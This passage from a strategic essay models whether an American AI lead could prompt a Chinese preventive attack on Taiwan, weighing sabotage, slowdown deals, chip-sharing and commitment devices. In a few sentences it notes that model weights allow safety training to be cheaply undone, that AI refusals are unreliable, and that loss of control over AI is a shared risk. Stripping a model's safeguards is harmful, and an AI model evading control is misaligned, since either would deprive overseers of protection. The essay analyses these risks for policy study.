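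In the CSIS games, many Chinese teams took the nuclear gamble because they thought defeat might end Communist Party rule. Blair thinks even an attack short of invasion would endanger the party's hold on power. Neither judgement rests on a calculation. The party's behaviour suggests it takes political risk seriously. Yun Sun, in Foreign Affairs, finds an attack in 2027 hard to imagine because the party will hold a congress that autumn and wants absolute stability beforehand.

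### Putting the costs into the model

Converting these losses into c_B requires an estimate of how much Taiwan is worth to Beijing. If China's economic loss halves each year after the first, it totals 22 per cent of one year's GDP. That loss equals 2.2 on the model's scale if Beijing would give up one year's GDP to control Taiwan for ever, or 1.1 if it would give up two years' GDP. Replacing the ships and aircraft would probably add less than 1 per cent of GDP.

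Suppose, as before, that China's leaders value their survival at 100, ten times as much as Taiwan. Each 1 per cent chance that a war ends their rule, through nuclear attack or defeat, then adds 1 to c_B.

The same method gives c_U. America would lose about 13 per cent of a year's GDP in total, and the table assumes that Washington would give up a full year's GDP, half a year's or a quarter of a year's for control over Taiwan's future. The table also adds a little for military losses and nuclear risk. Its last two rows assume that AI is certain to end Beijing's chance of victory permanently within a year.

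| | Low costs | Middle costs | High costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Beijing would pay for Taiwan, in years of China's GDP | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| China's economic loss | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Chance that the war ends Party rule | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| Cost of that risk | 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| c_B | 1.6 | 4.2 | 9.4 |
| c_U | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
| Lowest p at which no deal works | 40% | 79% | Impossible |
| Lowest p at which Beijing attacks if Washington takes the whole surplus | 26% | 52% | Impossible |

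Only the fall in GDP comes from a published model. The value each government places on Taiwan, the value of survival and the chance that the Party falls are arbitrary, and they largely determine the answer. The low column looks optimistic, since it puts the chance that a war between nuclear powers would end Party rule at only 1 in 200. A leader who saw unification as his life's work might accept the low economic figure, but he would still have to believe that the war would stay limited.

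### Which odds leave room for a preventive attack

Beijing's overall chance of winning depends on whether the United States fights. The next table assumes China would have an 80 per cent chance of winning if Taiwan fought alone. That figure is also arbitrary, and Blair would probably call it too high. The fourth column shows how far p would fall if AI made American forces unbeatable but did not help Taiwan when it fought alone.

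| Beijing's odds if the United States fights | Chance that it fights | p today | Fall caused by AI | Would Beijing attack if Washington takes the whole surplus? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 17% | 9 points | No |
| 10% | 50% | 45% | 5 points | No |
| 40% | 90% | 44% | 36 points | At low costs |
| 40% | 50% | 60% | 20 points | At low and middle costs |

If Washington offered all the compensation it could, a deal would remain possible in every row, though the third row comes close to the limit if costs are low. The danger would increase if the US also used AI to develop weapons good enough for Taiwan to defend itself alone. Beijing could then lose its whole chance of winning, and if costs were low, no deal would work in the last three rows.

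Doubts about American resolve raise Beijing's odds of winning today, which makes any attack more tempting. But they also reduce how far American AI could lower those odds later, because better American forces would not matter in a war the United States stayed out of. When the chance of American intervention drops from 90 to 50 per cent in the first two rows, p rises from 17 to 45 per cent, while the fall in p caused by AI shrinks from 9 points to 5.

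If China's odds of winning are poor today, it would gain little by attacking early. In the first row, war now is worth only 0.1 to Beijing even at low costs, so almost any peace is better. Beijing might have hoped to raise its odds to 60 per cent by 2035 and might fear that American AI would prevent this. Attacking now, with a 17 per cent chance of winning, would not secure the better odds, because they depend on an army that China has not built yet.

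Chinese leaders would act on their own estimate of the odds, and some of their information may be too optimistic. BladeAI, a Chinese start-up, published a simulation in September 2026 in which China disables much of Taiwan's defence within 48 hours. Antena 3 reports that the simulation leaves out any intervention by the United States or Japan, and that the company had marketed its targeting module to a Chinese military academy.

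## Sabotage, bargains and promises as alternatives to war

Even if an invasion of Taiwan would probably fail, Beijing would have other ways to respond to an American lead in AI. It could sabotage American AI projects, bargain for a smaller or slower shift in power, or rely on American promises of restraint. A preventive war would be rational only if it served Beijing better than any of these.

### Threatening sabotage

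Under a proposal for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), the United States and China would each threaten to disable the other's AI projects if the other came close to a monopoly on superintelligence. The attacks could range from cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. Supporters compare this to nuclear deterrence, because neither country would try to pull far ahead if it expected its rival to wreck the attempt.

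Delaney breaks the argument into three claims: China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence, it would respond with attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and Washington would then back down rather than risk a world war. He gives the claims probabilities of 70, 60 and 60 per cent, and multiplies them to get a chance of about 25 per cent that MAIM would slow AI development. These probabilities are one person's guesses, and he recognizes that the claims are not fully independent, since China would be less likely to attack if it expected fierce retaliation.

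Sabotage looks more attractive than an invasion because it would hit American AI directly, and Beijing could stop if Washington agreed to talk. In the worked example, delaying a war by a year saves Beijing a tenth of the war's cost. So if sabotage could reliably delay the American gain, it would be better for Beijing than an immediate attack on Taiwan, as long as each year of sabotage cost Beijing less than a tenth of what the war would.

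The risk of escalation would matter less if sabotage could lead only to the same war over Taiwan, since Beijing would be no worse off than if it had started that war at once. But attacks on American soil could lead to a much worse war. If that war cost Beijing 10 more than a war over Taiwan, a yearly risk of about 1 per cent would cancel the benefit of sabotage at war costs of 1, and a risk of about 3 per cent would do so at war costs of 3.

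The sabotage would also have to work. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticized the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, written for RAND, and Mazarr restated their objections in February 2026 in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argued that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the rival's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. The threat could also speed up the race, because a country that reached superintelligence before its rival struck might be able to prevent the strike. Mazarr and his colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watched the other so anxiously that mistakes became likely.

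Covert sabotage is safest for Beijing if Washington cannot tell who did it, but Washington would not learn from an unexplained data-centre failure what Beijing wants it to stop doing. Claiming responsibility would invite retaliation. Washington might also blame Beijing for an ordinary accident.

Delaney answers some of these objections. He argues that NATO has no published rule on what a Russian aircraft must do before a member shoots it down, yet the uncertainty restrains Russia. China could also begin with small attacks, which would show Washington what China would not tolerate and leave time for negotiation. Delaney thinks AI computing is centralized enough to be relatively easy to sabotage, whereas Mazarr expects there to be too many targets.

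Delaney's reply is more convincing on thresholds than on reliability. A vague threat may make Washington more cautious, but Beijing would be relying on that threat to prevent a shift in power it could not later reverse. If war costs were low, Beijing could tolerate very little risk that the US would make the gain anyway. Mazarr also objects to the nuclear comparison. The superpowers avoided war with each other during the Cold War because neither could strike first and escape retaliation, but MAIM would depend on both countries being able and willing to strike first.

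Sabotage might also accompany a war over Taiwan rather than replace it. Delaney observes that attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish once fighting over the island began.

### How likely a preventive attack is

In *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the RAND version of their working paper, Burdette and Demelash identify four variables that affect a state's decision to attack: the nature of the expected shift in power, how well each preventive strategy would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. "Conflict" here includes a stronger rival making excessive demands without fighting.

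In the worked example, Δ is the size of the shift, q is its probability, and c_B is Beijing's cost. The fourth variable corresponds to the share of the bargaining surplus that Beijing expects a stronger Washington to take. The example has no symbol for the second variable because it assumes that victory settles the dispute, though victory in a war over Taiwan might not.

Burdette and Demelash expect the pressure to attack to be greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. After working through three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash estimate that the overall chance of war is low. The scenarios also suggest that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

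This comparison implies that if the United States reached AGI first, an American attack on Chinese AI projects would be more likely than the Chinese attack on Taiwan that people usually warn about. A state with AGI knows the technology works and may be able to use it to attack with smaller losses, while a state trying to prevent its rival's monopoly has to act on a forecast, probably against a stronger opponent. Chinese leaders who expected an American attack would have another reason to fear an American monopoly.

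In a role-playing game about the AI race, teams playing governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its most powerful AI, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). The designers say this concern has been rising over time. But players lose nothing when a game ends in war, so the result is better evidence that people can think of attacking than that a government would attack.

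Jack Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, sees a problem for people who advise governments, because leaders who understand how powerful AI could become may prepare for it better but may also be more willing to attack. The problem applies to Anthropic, which Clark co-founded and which has put considerable effort into telling governments about AI's potential power.

### Living with a rival's lead

Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium" between the two countries. Each government would formally commit not to strike the other's AI programme, improve its intelligence about that programme, and keep investing so that it did not fall decisively behind. Most importantly, each would harden its data centres, networks and infrastructure so that no sudden attack could leave it unable to respond.

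His proposal depends on his expectation that superintelligence will come through many small steps and arrive unevenly, so that a country might lead in one field while lagging in another. He also reports that most accounts of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition, in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. If he is right, Beijing's chance of winning would not fall enough in any one year to come near the threshold for war, and modest reassurance might be enough. But a sudden shift would make the promise not to strike hardest to keep when both countries needed it most. He accepts that there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem.

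Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend something similar for the United States. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons, so that it could avoid disaster whatever course AI took. It would not try to win the race or restrict its pace. The strategy draws on the measures that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

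Beijing could adopt its own version of this strategy by dispersing its data centres and protecting its nuclear forces. That would cost much less than a war, but it would be less reassuring to a leader who cared mainly about Taiwan.

Hardening American data centres without building more chip-packaging plants could make Taiwan a more attractive target. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that AI development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. But if data centres in Texas became hard to damage while their chips still came from Hsinchu, Taiwan would be the weakest point in the supply chain. Mazarr's promise not to attack AI programmes would likewise need to define whether Taiwanese chip factories counted as part of the American programme.

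### Agreeing to slow down

Slower AI progress would leave more room for a deal, but the delay would have to be long. Suppose Beijing's chance of winning fell from 50 to 5 per cent and war costs were 1. Beijing would still attack if the fall took three years. If it took four, a deal would become possible, because peace would be worth up to 4.4 to Beijing and war would be worth 4.

Even that result assumes that Washington could give Beijing full control over Taiwan's future in the meantime. If the two countries kept today's even split until the shift was complete, the shift would have to take about twelve years. A pause of six months, or even two years, would be useful for other reasons but would not remove the motive for war in this example. The required delay would be shorter if the costs of war were higher.

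Each government also has reasons to refuse a slowdown. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does, so both choose sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each makes competition worse. Repeated play normally helps players cooperate because each can punish the other later. It would help less if one player could win so decisively that the other could no longer punish it.

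Root finds conditions for cooperation only after adding dangers that threaten both countries and accumulate over time, such as misuse by terrorists or a loss of control over AI. RAND has modelled a similar choice, in which each government weighs the benefits of reaching AGI first against the risks of going faster. In both cases, a slowdown becomes more likely if leaders fear AI itself as well as the country that has it. Delaney argues that if China were worried enough to sabotage American projects, it would probably also agree to limit its own.

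An equal slowdown in AI development would affect the two countries differently in the Taiwan Strait. China's forces there are still improving for reasons that have little to do with AI, so a long pause would give China more time to build ships and missiles before American AI could offset them. Washington might therefore insist on military limits as well. China would be wary of preserving an American lead in AI.

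The chance of reaching a deal also depends on timing. CNAS (2026) divides the race into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the verge of it, one has it, and both have it. A slowdown would probably be easiest to agree on in the first phase, when either country might still lose, and hardest in the third, when the leader would have to surrender its advantage. But CNAS warns that the phases may blur together if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can observe its arrival. The two countries would then disagree about whether an agreement meant to start when one of them was "close to AGI" should take effect.

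As of late 2026, an agreed slowdown looks unlikely. Frelinger and Mueller do not propose changing the pace of AI development, and Mazarr wants the United States to keep investing. CNAS advises Washington to manage the tension between rivalry and coordination, and considers full cooperation unrealistic. The two governments' AI dialogue covers incidents and testing, but not limits on development. RAND researchers argue that some cooperation would probably leave both countries better off, but that it will take deliberate diplomacy. Agreement on how to test models could still be a start, because neither government can enforce a limit on capabilities that the two measure differently.

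### Sharing AI, selling chips and checking compliance

Washington could also reduce the shift in power by sharing what causes it, which would apply Chadefaux's idea of bargaining over power. But some forms of sharing would be easier for Washington to reverse than others.

If China used American models over the internet, Washington could cut off access within hours, so Beijing could not rely on it in a crisis, when it would need it most. Chips are harder to take back. A Chinese company that had bought a million of them could keep using them after sales stopped, although it would gradually fall behind as American companies bought newer ones. A model's weights would be the most durable concession, because Washington could not recover a file that China had copied. A cautious president would be least willing to hand them over for the same reason. Even with the weights, China might lack the compute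 to run as many copies as the United States.

| Concession | What Beijing could check | What could stay hidden | Could Washington reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access to models | Whether the service works | Better models kept for American use | Immediately |
| Chip sales | How many chips arrive and how fast they are | Better chips kept at home | It could stop new sales but not recover old chips |
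| Model weights | Whether the model runs as promised | Stronger successors | No |
| A limit on compute | Large data centres and their power supply | Small or secret sites, and better algorithms | Yes, but new data centres take time to build |
| A limit on capabilities | Tests of known models | Unknown models, and changes made after testing | Yes, perhaps within weeks |

Patell and Guest explain why capabilities are so hard to verify. China would have to believe that the powerful American AI systems it knows about cannot or will not help to destroy it, and that there are no others. The first claim is difficult to check because Washington would want to keep its methods secret, and because anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo much of its safety training. To check the second, inspectors might have to track much of the computing in the United States.

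Special hardware might eventually enforce some limits by restricting what a chip can do, but Patell and Guest report that it could take several years to develop. If the shortest AI forecasts are right, that would be too late.

Compute is therefore the most practical thing for a treaty to limit. Inspectors could count chips as they counted missiles under older arms control treaties, without having to know how good the other side's engineers were. But algorithms would keep improving, so a treaty that froze the number of chips would slow the shift in power without stopping it.

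### Why promises of restraint are weak

Washington could keep its lead but promise not to abuse it. Patell and Guest compare several ways the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even with a decisive strategic advantage.

One method is to **tie its hands**, which means ensuring that it would lose something by breaking the promise later. A president could make a public commitment, for example, and face disgrace if he broke it. In Patell and Guest's model, this restrains an aggressive government only if the loss from breaking the promise is at least as large as the gain from domination. Damage to reputation is unlikely to be that large a loss. American voters might not punish a president for breaking his word to a rival, and other countries would have little power to punish a state that no longer needed them.

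**Sunk costs**, which the United States would pay whether or not it kept its word, work even less well. Suppose a war would cost Washington 3, and domination would be worth 10 to an aggressive government but nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would pay up to 3 to avoid a preventive war. The aggressive one would pay up to 13, because avoiding the war would also let it dominate China later. No payment could therefore prove that Washington was restrained, because an aggressive government would pay any amount that a restrained one would.

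A deposit would be better, because Washington would get it back only by keeping its word. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if Washington attacked. But the deposit would have to be enormous, and a sum that is large today might matter little to a country that AI had made much richer. Patell and Guest also mention historical artefacts as a possible deposit, since AI would not make them more plentiful. A sufficiently powerful United States might also steal its deposit back.

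The most convincing measures would **remove the United States' option to attack**. It could build AI systems that refuse to help overthrow other governments, or weapons that fire only after an enemy attack. Developers cannot yet make AI refuse reliably, and a system that did refuse might still help to build a successor that would not. It might also make scientific discoveries that the armed forces could turn into weapons without its help. Defensive weapons would have to make up a large share of the American arsenal and correctly identify who attacked first, even if either government tried to deceive them.

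A penalty could also take effect automatically. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, a complaint would restore United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to stop them, and Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in 2025. A similar arrangement for the United States would be much harder, because Washington would have to let a mechanism it did not control disable some of its military data centres or weapons.

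### Changing governments and realistic doubt

Promises are even weaker when governments can change. Patell and Guest show that a rival should keep the peace only if the loss it would suffer from a broken promise, multiplied by the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive, is no greater than the loss it would suffer from war.

This condition is easy to apply to Taiwan. Suppose Beijing has an even chance of winning a war now, and a restrained Washington would keep today's even split for ever. An aggressive one would leave Beijing with nothing from next year, which would cost it 4.5. If the chance of this is s, Beijing should keep the peace when

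**s ≤ c_B/4.5.**

The table also shows the risk Beijing could accept if the promise might break in any later year, and if AI had only a one-in-four chance of giving Washington the power to take everything.

| Beijing's war costs | Highest acceptable chance that Washington breaks its word next year | Highest acceptable chance of a break in each four-year presidential term | Highest acceptable chance next year if the shift is only 25% likely |
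|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 11% | 89% |
| 2 | 44% | 26% | Any |
| 3 | 67% | 52% | Any |

At war costs of 1, Beijing would need to be almost 90 per cent sure that the United States would keep its promise through each presidential term. That confidence would be hard to reach, because American policy on chip exports has changed direction several times within a few years. At costs of 3, Beijing could accept a promise that was more likely than not to be broken within a single term.

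At war costs of 1, Beijing's doubts about a decisive American advantage could raise the acceptable chance of betrayal next year from 22 to 89 per cent, as the last column shows.

Beijing could tolerate a much smaller risk of betrayal if it feared for the survival of the Chinese state. If it would lose another 100 from the state's destruction and 1 from war, even a 1 per cent chance of betrayal would be too high. If the chance of a decisive American advantage were only one in four, Beijing could accept a chance of betrayal of up to about 4 per cent. But these figures assume that a war over Taiwan would remove the threat to the state, which is doubtful.

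### An American promise about Taiwan

The restraint that Patell and Guest discuss concerns the survival of other countries. Even if Washington fully convinced Beijing that the US would never try to overthrow the Communist Party, Beijing could still fear losing Taiwan for good.

Some of their measures would even affect the two fears in opposite ways. They suggest weapons that disable themselves on entering a rival's airspace. American missiles that worked over the strait but not over the mainland would make China safer but could still sink an invasion fleet. Another of their proposals is to write respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI systems should behave. Beijing would say that respect for Chinese sovereignty means refusing to help Taiwan defend itself, which Washington could not accept.

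Washington could separately promise not to take the steps on Taiwan that Beijing most fears from a stronger United States, such as recognizing the island's independence or putting American bases there. Beijing could easily see whether Washington kept this promise, but by the time Washington began building a base, Beijing might be too weak to respond.

The two countries have tried something like this before. In a joint communiqué of August 1982, Washington said that it intended to reduce its arms sales to Taiwan gradually. President Reagan privately recorded that the reductions depended on China's commitment to a peaceful solution. Ten years later, during an election campaign, President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to the island. American officials could argue that conditions had changed, since China was buying advanced Russian fighters. To Beijing, the sale looked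 like a broken promise, and it would judge any new promise about AI-enabled weapons with that in mind.

Constraining a president would also be unusually difficult. Patell and Guest suggest that Congress could gain more say over the use of force, which would make a surprise attack on China less likely. But Congress has usually been friendlier to Taiwan than presidents have, and the Taiwan Relations Act requires the United States to provide defensive arms. So a president might face more criticism at home for keeping a promise to limit those arms than for breaking it.

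If AI ended Beijing's chance of winning, Washington could gain the half of the stake that Beijing now holds. On the lowest of the earlier assumptions, that Washington would pay a quarter of a year's GDP for full control over Taiwan's future, that half is worth about $4 trillion. A deposit meant to deter Washington from taking it would have to be at least as large, or roughly four years of current spending on AI chips and data centres. No president is likely to propose this. A smaller deposit might still help if something else, such as the risk of nuclear war, already discouraged Washington from pressing its advantage.

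### A Chinese promise not to attack

Beijing could promise not to attack Taiwan in return for American limits on AI or arms. Its promise would matter mainly until the shift in power was complete, because an attack after that would be unlikely to succeed, while Washington's would have to hold for decades afterward. But the period before the shift was complete is also when Beijing would have the most reason to break its promise.

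China has never promised not to use force over Taiwan, and Xi told the party congress in 2022 that it never would. Its record in Hong Kong would make such a promise harder to believe. In 1984 China promised the city a high degree of autonomy until 2047, but in 2020 it imposed a national security law that ended most organized opposition there.

China already has something like a deposit abroad. It holds more than $3 trillion in foreign reserves, many of them in the currencies of countries that might oppose an invasion. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022, so Beijing knows what it could lose. China has made this deposit smaller over the past decade by reducing its holdings of American government bonds, although it also had financial reasons to do so.

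China could also give up some of its ability to attack by scrapping landing ships and invasion barges. Satellites could confirm this, and replacements would take years to build. But if China did this alone, it would cause the fall in p that Beijing feared. It would make sense only in stages, with Washington and Taipei giving up some weapons each time China gave up some ships. Beijing would still have its missiles and civilian ferries and could still blockade the island, so Taiwan would need to keep many of its defences.
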